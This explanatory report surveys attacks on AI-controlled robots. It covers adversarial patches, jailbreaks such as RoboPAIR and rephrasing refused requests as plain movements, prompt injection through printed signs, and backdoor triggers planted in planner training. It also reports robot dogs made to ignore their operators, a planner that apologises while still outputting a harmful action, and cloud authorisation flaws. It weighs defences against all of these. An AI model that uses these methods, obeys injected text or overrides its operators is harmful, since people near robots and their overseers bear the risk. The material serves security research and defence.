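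Conditions favoured the attacker, who had partial access to the model's internals and used an 18 cm wide patch that faced the camera. The tests on the real arm also did not include an ordinary printed square of the same size, so some of the failures may have come from the presence of an unfamiliar object on the table.

Han and colleagues compared computed patches with an ordinary picture on simulated tasks. They computed these "physical" patches on a version of OpenVLA trained with real-world footage. The robot failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place. With the computed patch, it failed 100% under white-box access and 79.3% under black-box access. The ordinary picture therefore raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points, and the black-box attack raised it by about 40 more.

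By default, the black-box version queried the model about 200,000 times for each patch. A company could presumably make this much harder by limiting or monitoring queries, but an attacker who buys the same robot can query it in private.

Han and colleagues also printed a patch for a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, carried on when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This was a demonstration on one task, without a measured success rate, but it suggests that an attacker could stop and restart a robot at will.

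Extra cameras offer only partial protection. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, printed a pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm and placed it near a two-armed robot with three cameras. Across five real-world tasks, average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% with the RDT model and from 60.2% to 28.4% with the Pi0 model. The researchers did not state the number of trials or run a test with a plain ball.

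In simulation, the ball cut RDT's success on the easier tasks by 32 points when all three cameras could see it and by 16 when only one could. A second camera therefore helps mainly when it can't see the attacker's object. The wrist cameras were more vulnerable than the overhead one, probably because the model relies on them for close work.

In the same simulations, Pi0 succeeded about 75% of the time on a clean table, and the ball reduced this to about 36%. Random lighting, changed materials and stray objects reduced it to about the same level without any attack. A robot this sensitive to clutter isn't ready for a busy ward, even if no one tries to sabotage it.

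### Transfer between models

A patch computed to make one model err often works on others, probably because models trained on similar data rely on similar features. Liu, Lin and colleagues computed a patch against a robot model called FastWAM and tried it, unchanged, on four other models in simulation. They also tried a patch of random pixels. Each figure below is the average share of tasks completed over 400 trials.

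| Model | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastWAM (used to compute the patch) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random patch had little effect on LaWAM, so the computed pattern caused nearly all of that model's collapse. On FastWAM, any patch caused about half of the damage, whatever its pattern.

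Transfer attacks seem to be improving quickly. Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, which is about a year older than theirs. Under that attack, the four other models still completed between 49% and 81% of their tasks. But the team had to adapt the method to FastWAM themselves, and its inventors might have made it more effective.

The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. Cosmos Policy completed 39% of its tasks when the patch, a 25 cm square, lay under the object the robot had to move, and 75% to 91% when it lay at any of three other places on the table. An attacker therefore has to know roughly what the robot will handle and get close enough to put a patch under it.

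An attacker who can do this can also choose which part of a task to disrupt. In tasks with two objects to move, Liu, Lin and colleagues placed the patch under the second object. The robot completed the task in only 7 of 300 runs, and in 265 of the 293 failures it had already handled the first object correctly.

All five models performed the same tasks from a simulated benchmark called LIBERO. Robots trained on a company's own tasks and cameras may have less in common, so a patch might transfer less well.

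### What the success rates measure

These experiments count an attack as successful whenever the robot doesn't finish its task, so an arm that stands still until time runs out would count the same as one that swings into a person. The figures therefore don't show how often a patch would cause a dangerous movement. The objects the robots handled were bottles, toys and bread. Standing still may be harmful when a delivery robot is carrying a blood sample, but it is usually the safest way for an arm working beside people to fail.

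The targets were research models, most of them with published weights. A company can prevent a direct white-box attack by keeping its own model secret. But if the company started from a published model, as many probably do, an attacker could compute the patch on the published model and rely on it transferring to the company's.

Factories would need more reliable robots than OpenVLA, which failed 28% of the time on one of Wang and colleagues' two tasks and 42% on the other, with no patch present. But the results in simulation give little reason to think that more reliable robots will resist patches better. LaWAM completed 99% of its tasks without a patch, more than any of the other models, and only 37% with one.

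The patches were also large enough for a person to notice and remove, though they would be harder to spot in a warehouse full of labels and packaging than in a tidy laboratory. Han and colleagues used an image generator to make their patches look like ordinary pictures, so a worker might see one every day without suspecting it.

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that current vision-language-action models have this weakness and that a printed object can exploit it. They aren't enough to estimate how often a patch would make a deployed robot err, since that also depends on who has a motive to attack and who can get near the robot.

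### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacks. In ordinary training, software adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce its average error. Adversarial training reduces the error under the worst change that an attacker could make:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The software alternates between the two parts. It computes a change δ that makes the current model err, adjusts the model to resist it, then repeats the process on the adjusted model. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies this loop to the visual encoder, the part of a robot model that converts the image into numbers for the rest. Searching for each δ makes training slow. *RobustVLA* (2025) recommends more search steps for a stronger defence, but each one adds time. It also found that training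 on small changes was enough to protect a model against larger noise.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested adversarial training on a real robot arm with four tasks and 100 trials for each task and condition. The average success rate was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one. Adversarial training on each task raised the rate with the patch in view to 48.5%, recovering nearly 60% of the loss.

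This may overstate the protection, because the attacker had computed the patch against the undefended model. In simulation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues let the attacker compute a new patch against the defended model. On long tasks, training had raised success under attack from 10.0% to 85.2%, but the new patch lowered it to 43.8%. On a set of shorter tasks, the new patch lowered success only from 96.2% to 85.4%.

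Training against one attack may also give no protection against another. A second model, trained to resist one type of patch, completed only 1% to 3% of its tasks against a type that works by diverting attention. A different training method protected the model about equally well against both types. With that method, it completed about 73% of the shorter tasks and 43% of the long ones, compared with 79% and 54% when there was no patch. It is unknown whether the method would protect against a third type.

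The defence can transfer between models, as patches do. Zhang, Yang and colleagues subtracted a visual encoder's original parameters from its parameters after adversarial training. They combined the differences from two tasks and added the result to a model that had learned another task. On the real arm, this raised success under attack to 45.8%, almost as much as adversarial training on the task itself. The method works only between models with the same architecture and starting point, but it could save a company from repeating adversarial training for every job its robots learn.

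### Filtering the image

A filter is meant to remove the patch before the image reaches the model, which avoids retraining, but simple filters barely help. Wang and colleagues found that image compression lowered their attack's average success rate in simulation from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%. A pattern that has to work after being printed and photographed can probably withstand mild compression too.

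*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot model's attention to find the patch. The software looks for places that persistently hold the model's attention, discounting the arm and gripper, whose position it knows. It then tries local edits to each suspicious place and chooses one that frees the model's attention from that place without making the robot's next movement less certain. In simulation, this raised the robot's success rate under one attack from 0% to 52.9%. Across four kinds of attack, the defended robot completed between 38% and 55% of its tasks.

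The filter takes about 549 milliseconds per control step. An arm moving at 20 cm per second travels 11 cm in that time, so the robot would have to work slowly.

Removing a patch late may also fail to save the task. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a patch partway through simulated tasks. The robot finished 78% of the time when they removed the patch as soon as it began to affect the arm's movements, but only 36% of the time when they waited two more seconds. When they instead gave the robot random errors as large as those the patch had caused, it finished 87% to 90% of the time. As in the linear example, the direction of the errors mattered much more than their size.

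This is probably because the arm has by then knocked something over or reached a position that was not in its training data. The arm with the bread probably recovered so easily because the patch had only made it stand still.

### Certified bounds

Tests of adversarial training and filtering can show only that a robot resisted the attacks tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks by someone who knows the defence. In the linear example, the proof is simple arithmetic. The 5% patch can shift the score by at most 2.5 from mid-grey, so no such patch can flip a score of 3.

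Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, obtain a guarantee for deep networks by covering up parts of the image. They assume that the patch fits inside a square of known size but could be anywhere. They prepare a set of masks such that at least one will completely cover any patch of that size. For each decision, the software then goes through these steps:

1. It covers the image with one mask and records the movement that the model chooses.
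2. It keeps that mask, adds each of the masks in turn as a second cover, and records the movement each time.
3. If all these movements are close to the one from step 1, the robot carries out the movement from step 1. If not, the software starts again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must have hidden the patch completely, so the attacker could not influence the movement recorded with that mask. The chosen movement is close to this movement, whatever the patch looks like.

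The guarantee doesn't apply if the patch is larger than the limit or if the attacker uses several patches in different places. It certifies only that the movement is close to what the model would have chosen with the patch hidden, which doesn't help if the masks hide the cup the robot is supposed to pick up. It also takes a lot of computing. With 64 masks, one of the arrangements Lu and colleagues tried, each decision requires at least 65 runs of the model and could require more than 4,000.

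In simulation, one model completed 94% of its tasks under patch attack with every decision certified. π0 completed 83.5%, but only 61.8% with every decision certified. Results were weaker on a real robot arm, which succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with both the patch and the defence. Only three of those six had every decision certified. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance.

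When no movement passes the check, CertVLA uses the most consistent one it has found, without a guarantee. A designer could make the robot stop instead, which would be safer for people nearby, but an attacker could then halt the robot with any patch that makes the check fail.

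## Attacks on robots that take instructions in words

An adversarial patch makes a model misjudge the scene, but a robot that takes instructions in words can also go wrong when its model understands them correctly, because they may come from an attacker. Researchers have used user commands, printed signs and triggers hidden in training to make such robots, or the models that plan for them, follow harmful instructions, often in more than half of trials. However, most of these tests used simulators or older language models. The checks that stop the most attacks also tend to block a lot of ordinary work.

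### How a request becomes a plan

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital delivery robot to take a blood sample to the laboratory and collect a parcel from the pharmacy on the way back. Some newer robots pass such requests to a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The robot's software sends the model a single text containing the manufacturer's standing instructions, a list of functions the robot can perform (such as driving to a named room or opening its drawer), a description of the surroundings and the nurse's request. The model returns a list of functions to run, and ordinary software runs them in order.

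Vision-language models also accept camera images. Software converts the image and the text into the same kind of internal numbers, and the language model processes them together. A sentence written on a wall can therefore change the robot's plan much as a sentence from the nurse can.

This design does not firmly separate the owner's orders from other text. In an ordinary database, programmers can mark a customer's name as data, so the computer never runs it as a command. Developers have no equivalent way to guarantee that a language model won't follow commands contained in other text. They train models to prioritize the standing instructions, but this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can search for inputs that override it.

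*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) sorts attacks on these robots into jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors, which require different kinds of access. A jailbreak has to come from someone who can give the robot requests. Prompt injection doesn't, since a visitor could tape a notice to a corridor wall for the robot's camera to pick up. A backdoor requires access to the training data before the robot arrives, which an engineer at the supplier might have. A password would keep strangers from giving the robot orders, but it wouldn't stop the camera from picking up the notice or remove a behaviour the engineer had already planted.

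### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot doesn't have. In *BADROBOT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried 100 existing jailbreak prompts on a robot planner. The planner produced harmful actions for 25% of plain harmful requests, but for only 1% to 14% of the same requests with a jailbreak added, depending on the type of jailbreak. Many of the prompts made the model accept the request but stop responding as the controller of a robot.

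Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* with an automated method called RoboPAIR. One language model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. A second model scores how harmful the answer is, and a third scores whether the robot could carry it out. The first model uses both scores to rewrite the request, for up to ten rounds.

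The researchers tested three systems: Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA; the Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner; and the Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree that used GPT-3.5. They chose seven harmful tasks for each, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting a pedestrian, and tried each task five times. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on every system. Plain requests succeeded five times on Dolphins, once on the Jackal and three times on the Go2.

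Dolphins wrote plans in response to short video clips and did not drive a vehicle, so its result shows only that it would propose a collision. The Go2 result is the most realistic of the three because the researchers read their prompts aloud through the manufacturer's phone app and the robot dog performed the movements.

A much simpler method worked almost as well. After a robot refused a harmful request, the researchers asked again, describing little more than the movements. This succeeded in 35 of 35 attempts on Dolphins, 32 of 35 on the Jackal and 34 of 35 on the Go2. A robot dog that refuses to deliver a bomb will still walk forward and sit down when asked, which are the same movements the delivery requires. It's unclear whether this should count as getting around the model's training, since nothing in the second request is harmful in itself. Robey and colleagues conclude, as Ma and colleagues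 do, that whether a movement is harmful depends on the situation.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested RoboPAIR and four other attacks in a household simulator, using 300 harmful instructions ranging from starting fires to poisoning. With GPT-4o as the planner, an average of 47.7% of attacks led to the intended harm, and RoboPAIR's rate was 49.7%. The team repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, and found largely the same pattern.

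The drop from 100% to about 50% may partly reflect planners' incompetence rather than improved safety. Harm counted only if it occurred in the simulator, and the GPT-4o planner completed only 65% of its safe tasks, so some harmful plans probably failed because the planner couldn't carry them out. A more capable planner might refuse more often, but it would also carry out more of the plans it accepted. Neither planner is among the strongest current models, so the tests don't show which effect is larger.

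### Why a refusal may not stop the movement

A robot can refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway. Many planners return a structured answer with one field for the spoken reply and another for the actions. Zhang and colleagues show a case in which GPT-3.5, told to attack someone with a knife, wrote an apology in the reply field but still put the movement in the action field. Because the speech software and the motor software each read only their own field, the robot apologises while carrying out the action.

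Zhang and colleagues think this happens because developers have trained models to refuse harmful requests mostly in ordinary language, and much less in code. They exploited this gap by insisting on a complete, structured answer. They also tried giving the model a role to play, and replacing a harmful request with an innocent-sounding one that has the same result. They tested these attacks on a real robot arm with GPT-4-turbo as its planner. The arm was unsafe even without these attacks, performing the harmful action in 22.9% of trials when the researchers simply asked. The rate rose to an average of 68.6% across the three methods.

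One remedy is to compare the two fields and cancel the action if they disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested a check of this kind on a smaller model, LLaVA-1.5. It reduced the success rate of the structured-answer attack from 36% to 21%, but that of the innocent-sounding requests only from 60% to 58%, probably because a model that doesn't classify a request as harmful will accept it in both fields.

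Vision-language-action models output movements directly, so they may produce no reply to compare. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes experiments by Jones and colleagues in which text attacks could make commonly used models of this kind produce any movement in their range. The effect often lasted well into the task. These attacks give more precise control than jailbreaking a planner, which can only choose from its list of functions.

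### Prompt injection through signs

An attacker who can't talk to a robot can still place text in view of its camera. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes this as environmental indirect prompt injection, because the hostile text reaches the model through the robot's surroundings.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied an attacker who can display a sign but can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker has black-box access to the vision-language model and knows the standing instructions that the vehicle's software gives the model. Assuming the attacker knows these instructions is stronger than it sounds, but plausible, because Robey and colleagues got the Go2 to reveal its own just by asking repeatedly.

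The attack starts with a language model, which proposes short phrases. Software tests each phrase on pictures of the scene and lists the promising ones. A search program then tries combinations of wording and colour and keeps those that work across several pictures, much as attackers compute a patch to work across many views.

Burbano and colleagues report success rates of up to 95.5% for a drone tracking a car, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing. Their detailed results put the average for tracking slightly lower, at about 92%. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The team also tried the signs on pictures that the search program had not used:

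| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |

Without a sign, GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer, so the signs account for nearly all of its errors. InternVL, a smaller open model, made many of these errors even without a sign, and in the driving test the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it is better at recognising text. If so, making a model better at reading text could make this attack easier, unless developers also train it to ignore the right text.

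The same word could succeed or fail depending on how the sign looked. In one driving scene with pedestrians on the crossing, a sign telling the car to go ahead worked in one set of colours but not in another. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen wording succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% in optimised colours. Poor wording succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even in optimised colours. The wording therefore matters more, but the attack also depends on visual details that would make no difference to a human driver.

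Some of the signs gave false information that a human pilot might also believe if nothing contradicted it. In the tracking test, lettering on a civilian car identified it as the police car the drone was looking for. In the landing test, a sign described a dangerous roof as safe. The driving results are more troubling because the model could detect the reason to stop. In one test, GPT-4o's output stated that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but still instructed it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

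In a physical test, the team put printed signs in front of a small robotic car while another car blocked its way. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the car ahead, 92.5% when it was off to the side, and 4.3% when there was no sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%, respectively. These figures are based on the models' answers to photographs from the car's camera, not on actual collisions. Comparing the signs with one that had harmless text, rather than with no sign, would have shown more clearly how much the wording mattered.

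Some evidence suggests that wrong answers lead to wrong movements. In a flight simulator, a drone choosing between a clear roof and a cluttered one always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. With a misleading sign on the cluttered roof, it landed on that roof in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle kept changing.

### Public demonstrations on robot dogs

In 2026 two security teams showed similar attacks on real robot dogs. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, describes a demonstration by a team called BT6 at the Black Hat security conference in August. The team attacked a Unitree Go2 with two recent Google models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, only through the robot's standard camera and microphone. Speech near the robot could make it behave more aggressively, and a QR code could tell it to run up to a person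 and jump.

BT6 also described cases in which the robot ignored, delayed or reinterpreted its operator's later commands because of what the attacker had told it. This matters more than a single bad movement, because an operator who sees the dog charging will probably shout at it to stop, and it might not obey.

The other demonstration was at a security conference in Taiwan, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. The security company VicOne had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to raise its fists when it saw a picture of a boxer. When a researcher placed a flyer with words about combat in large print over the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch.

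VicOne's demonstration is weaker evidence than the Black Hat one because VicOne trained the model and taught it the punch. The flyer also covered part of the image, and VicOne sells protection for robots. Neither report gives a success rate, so the demonstrations show that prompt injection can affect real robots' movements but not how reliably. The Black Hat test does show that the problem persists in models built for robotics in 2026.

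Prompt injection can also be the first step of a larger attack. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao used it on a Unitree humanoid's AI agent to gain full control of the robot's software.

### Which text should a robot trust?

The simplest defence against hostile signs is to ignore all text in the camera's view, but a car has to obey road signs, including handwritten ones that a road worker holds up. Burbano and colleagues point out that a robot could instead accept instructions only from known people, though this works only where everyone entitled to give orders is known in advance. This approach might suit a household or a hospital ward, but a car on a public street needs to respond to strangers.

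A hospital could make its delivery robot take destinations only from a staff app and use text in the corridor only to recognise room numbers. A notice then couldn't redirect the robot to a different ward, provided that ordinary software sets the destination and the language model can't change it. A false room number could still mislead the robot. The robot would also lose some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive, because it could no longer follow a handwritten note about a blocked lift.

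### Backdoors

Data poisoning means doctoring a model's training data, and an attacker can do it just to make the model perform worse. A backdoor is harder to notice because it has no effect until the trigger appears.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in household robot planners. They assumed a common arrangement in which many robots share one large language model on a server, and each robot adds a small set of trained numbers that adapt the model to its job. The attacker can't change the shared model or the robot's hardware. The attacker must supply the training data for the added numbers or control the training, and later get a trigger word into a request.

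The training has two aims, which a single formula combines:

minimise over P: the average of L(F(P, x), y) + the average of L(F(P, x + t), y*)

Here F is the shared model, P is the added numbers, x is an ordinary request, y is the correct plan, t is the trigger, and y* is the attacker's harmful plan. L measures how far the model's plan is from the desired one. The first part trains the planner to work normally when there is no trigger. The second trains it to produce the harmful plan when the same request includes the trigger.

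Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven open models with two triggers each. When a trigger was present, the plans contained between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps. Without one, they contained almost none. These figures are for written plans and include partial credit. For example, a plan to find a knife, pick it up and cut someone's hand would score two thirds if it stopped before the cut, but partial credit makes little difference when scores are this close to 100%.

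The team then ran plans for six everyday tasks in a household simulator, with no triggers present. On average, five models with backdoors completed slightly more tasks than versions trained on clean data. For Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 70.7% with the backdoor and 68.8% without it. A buyer who tested the robot on ordinary tasks would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

A crude backdoor can be exposed when words other than its triggers set it off. When the researchers planted ten triggers chosen by hand, unrelated words in the same position set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. When they used software to choose triggers that the model could learn to tell apart from other words, the rate fell to 2.5%.

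In a laboratory demonstration, the team used a real robot arm with toy fruit, a toy knife and a model hand. They asked it to serve an apple, in a request that included a trigger. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the model hand. This single demonstration had no measured success rate, but it shows that a robot can physically carry out such a plan.

The most demanding assumption is that the attacker can access both the training and, later, the robot's requests. A disgruntled engineer at a supplier could tamper with the training, but would need another way to get an odd trigger word into a nurse's request months later. A trigger that a camera can pick up would be easier to deliver. Researchers have also developed backdoors for vision-language-action models, including SilentDrift and Flow-Hijack, but *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*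 (2026) lists both as tested only in simulation.

Ordinary tests can't reveal a good backdoor, so the first defence is to control who supplies and changes the training data. Al Nahian and colleagues also suggest masking random words in each request to see whether the plan changes sharply, which could expose a trigger, but this would slow the robot down considerably.

### Plan checkers

A plan checker looks at what the robot is about to do, so it can in principle catch a harmful plan whether it came from a user, a sign or a backdoor. But each step of a harmful plan may look harmless on its own. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee, with unrelated chores in between.

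PROTEA uses a separate language model as the judge. Software first removes all objects that the plan doesn't involve, so the judge has less to check. The judge then examines one action at a time. If it finds nothing wrong, another query to a language model predicts how the action would change the room, and the software stores the result. By the time the judge reaches the coffee step, the record should show that the cup contains bleach.

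Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on household plans into which they had inserted harmful behaviour. With three judge models, PROTEA caught 86% to 95% of the harmful plans, but 19% to 31% of its alarms were false. When the same models were simply given the whole plan at once, they caught 86% to 96%, and only 4% to 10% of their alarms were false. When they judged each step separately, they flagged harmless actions, such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels.

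PROTEA did help three other models that missed many harmful plans when they were given everything at once. Phi-4, for example, caught only 51% of harmful plans that way. Step-by-step checking may therefore be worthwhile for a robot that has to use a weaker model, but it isn't generally better.

The false-alarm figures probably understate the problem in everyday use, because harmful plans would be much rarer there than in a test set. Suppose a checker catches 92% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the checker will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. Hospital staff who deal with all of these may start approving plans without looking at them.

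Altaweel and colleagues assume the judge is trustworthy. This is reasonable if the judge is given only the plan and a list of objects. But if the list includes text copied from signs, an attacker might be able to mislead both the judge and the planner with the same sign.

### Guardrails and formal rules

A guardrail is any separate module that can block a robot's request, plan or action. Some guardrails use trained models, as PROTEA does, while others apply formal rules that software can check exactly. A rule might forbid the robot from ever entering the operating theatre, or from switching on the stove with paper on it. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen.

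Wang and colleagues tested six guardrails against the same five jailbreak attacks. The table shows results for four of them, with GPT-4o as the planner. One guardrail appears twice because the team tried it at two stages.

| Guardrail | Attacks that led to harm | Safe tasks wrongly stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.7% | 0% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules, checks each action) | 35.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard (trained model, checks the request) | 20.1% | 2.7% |
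| Llama Guard (trained model, checks the plan) | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| EMBGuard (trained model, checks the plan) | 19.6% | 31.1% |
| RoboSafe (rules written by a language model, checks each action) | 5.8% | 91.0% |

RoboSafe's low rate of harm is less impressive than it looks, because a switched-off robot would score 0% and 100%. Llama Guard had the best balance when it checked the request before planning began, but it still let a fifth of the attacks end in harm, which is far too many for a robot that handles knives or medicines.

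AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no computing time and rarely interfered, but they prevented only about a quarter of the harm. Fixed rules can cover only the dangers that somebody thought to write down. RoboGuard, another of the six, is meant to address this by having a language model adapt general safety rules to each scene before software checks the plan against them. It reduced harm to 23.9%, but safe tasks took 2.8 times as long. Its guarantee also depends on the adapted rules being correct, since the software will enforce a rule even if the language model got it wrong.

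Camera images made the trained guardrails less effective. When Llama Guard checked plans using the robot's view as well as the text, the rate of harm rose from 21.2% to 34.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary-looking kitchen makes a harmful instruction seem less alarming. But the share of safe tasks that Llama Guard stopped also fell, from 21.7% to 11.7%, so the image may have made the model less likely to object to anything.

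These results may be optimistic for two reasons. The attackers designed their prompts to get past the planner, and prompts designed to get past the guardrail as well would presumably succeed more often. RoboSafe also checked its rules against the simulator's exact record of every object, whereas a real robot relies on its sensors. A rule about paper on the stove won't help if the camera doesn't detect the paper. The comparison covered only hostile requests, so it provides little evidence about signs or backdoors.

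### Limits outside the language model

A safety limit is useful against these attacks only if the language model can't switch it off. Robey and colleagues found that they could get the Go2's language model to turn off obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into anything in its path. The manufacturer had included the switch among the functions available to the model.

The Jackal was better designed in this respect, because its planner could not bypass its list of functions or alter the software that controls its motors. All 35 RoboPAIR attempts still succeeded, because the permitted functions were enough to do harm. Designers therefore also need to limit what those functions can do, for example by setting a maximum speed or force, and to enforce the limits with a controller that takes no instructions from the model. An emergency stop should also work independently of the model,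 especially if a hostile instruction can make a robot ignore its operator's voice.

Such limits work even if nobody recognises the attack. A robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 50-kilogram delivery robot carries 36 joules at 1.2 metres per second but only about 2 joules at 0.3. Capping its speed near people makes a collision much less dangerous, whether the cause is a jailbreak, a sign, a backdoor or an ordinary fault. The drawback is that the robot is slower all day, even when nobody is attacking it.

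Physical limits can't prevent harm that requires no speed or force. A robot can pour bleach into a coffee cup slowly and gently, or deliver a blood sample to the wrong ward without touching anyone. For these cases the hospital still depends on plan checkers and guardrails, which miss some attacks and raise false alarms, or on a person who approves the riskier tasks.

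## Taking over robots through their software and networks

An attacker who controls a robot's software can command its motors directly, without deceiving a sensor or misleading a model. In 2026 researchers found ways to do this to a humanoid robot, a robot dog that armed forces use, and a common brand of robot vacuum. The robots, or the cloud services behind them, accepted commands without properly checking who had sent them. These flaws had little to do with AI. Confirmed takeovers of strangers' robots are rare and have mostly amounted to harassment, but AI is making flaws much easier to find.

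### Two checks on every command

Suppose a hospital delivery robot gets its commands from a staff app through the manufacturer's cloud service. When someone sends a command to open the drawer, the service should check who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender is allowed to do what it asks (authorisation). Authentication can use a password or a digital certificate, which is a file that a device uses to prove its identity. Authorisation might, for example, let a nurse open the drawer of the robot on their own ward, but not one in another hospital.

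A service can authenticate users correctly but still authorise them to access things they shouldn't. Its records will then show exactly who gained improper access, but they won't have prevented it.

The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run their own programs on a machine from somewhere else. An attacker who gets into the staff app can use only the functions it offers, such as sending the robot to a room, but one who can run code on the robot's main computer can also record from its camera, alter its map or remove any speed limit that a separate controller doesn't enforce.

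### A robot dog without a login

The Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics is a rugged four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes three flaws that Spanish researchers found in its control app. The simplest is the lack of a login, which lets anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi network open its administration page, watch through its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop.

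The second flaw lets an attacker with a modified app join a session while the real operator is driving, without the operator noticing. The third is that messages carry no cryptographic proof of their origin, so someone on the local network can disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

An emergency stop that anyone on the network can trigger gives attackers an easy way to disable a patrol robot. If the operator's stop button relies on the same connection, it may also fail just when an attacker has taken over the robot.

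The attacker must first get onto the robot's Wi-Fi, which rules out distant attackers. INCIBE lists no known exploitation of the three flaws, but also no fix. In October 2025 it had published an advisory, also listing no fix, on an earlier version in which missing encryption and authentication let an attacker impersonate the operator's tablet. Ghost Robotics may have made repairs without telling the agency, but two advisories nine months apart about the same kind of mistake are cause for concern.

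### Vacuums that could command one another

Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) describes how a researcher who uses the name tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum he had bought. He extracted the certificate that it used to identify itself to Amazon's cloud, which carries messages to and from Shark's machines. The certificate should have worked only for that vacuum, but it could also be used to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud.

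According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), tokay0 used the first vacuum's certificate to run commands on a second vacuum, a different model he also owned. He could steer it remotely. An attacker could also have read a vacuum's stored map of the home and its Wi-Fi password, and watched live video from models with a camera.

Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026). The certificate correctly identified one vacuum, and the cloud service then gave that vacuum access to the others. An attacker needed physical access to only one vacuum, which could be their own, so customers could not protect their vacuums by keeping strangers away from them.

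The number of vacuums at risk is less certain than the flaw itself. Over 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices sent a reply associated with the command feature. He inferred that these machines could run such commands, but Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) notes that he did not test or break into them individually. He proved the flaw on only two vacuums, though it plausibly affects hundreds of thousands because the mistake was in the cloud's permissions and not in any one machine.

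CyberInsider also reports that another Shark vacuum with older firmware had a certificate with stricter permissions, so not every vacuum could serve as the starting point for an attack. An attacker needed only one that could, however, and the older machine might still have been open to attack.

SharkNinja, the manufacturer, had known about the flaw since March 2026, as James reports in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (2026). The researcher published his findings on 13 July but withheld the code needed to exploit the flaw. SharkNinja fixed it a week later in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install. Publication carried some risk because it told attackers where to look, but it seems to have prompted the company to act after four months without a fix. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against customers.

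### A humanoid within Bluetooth range

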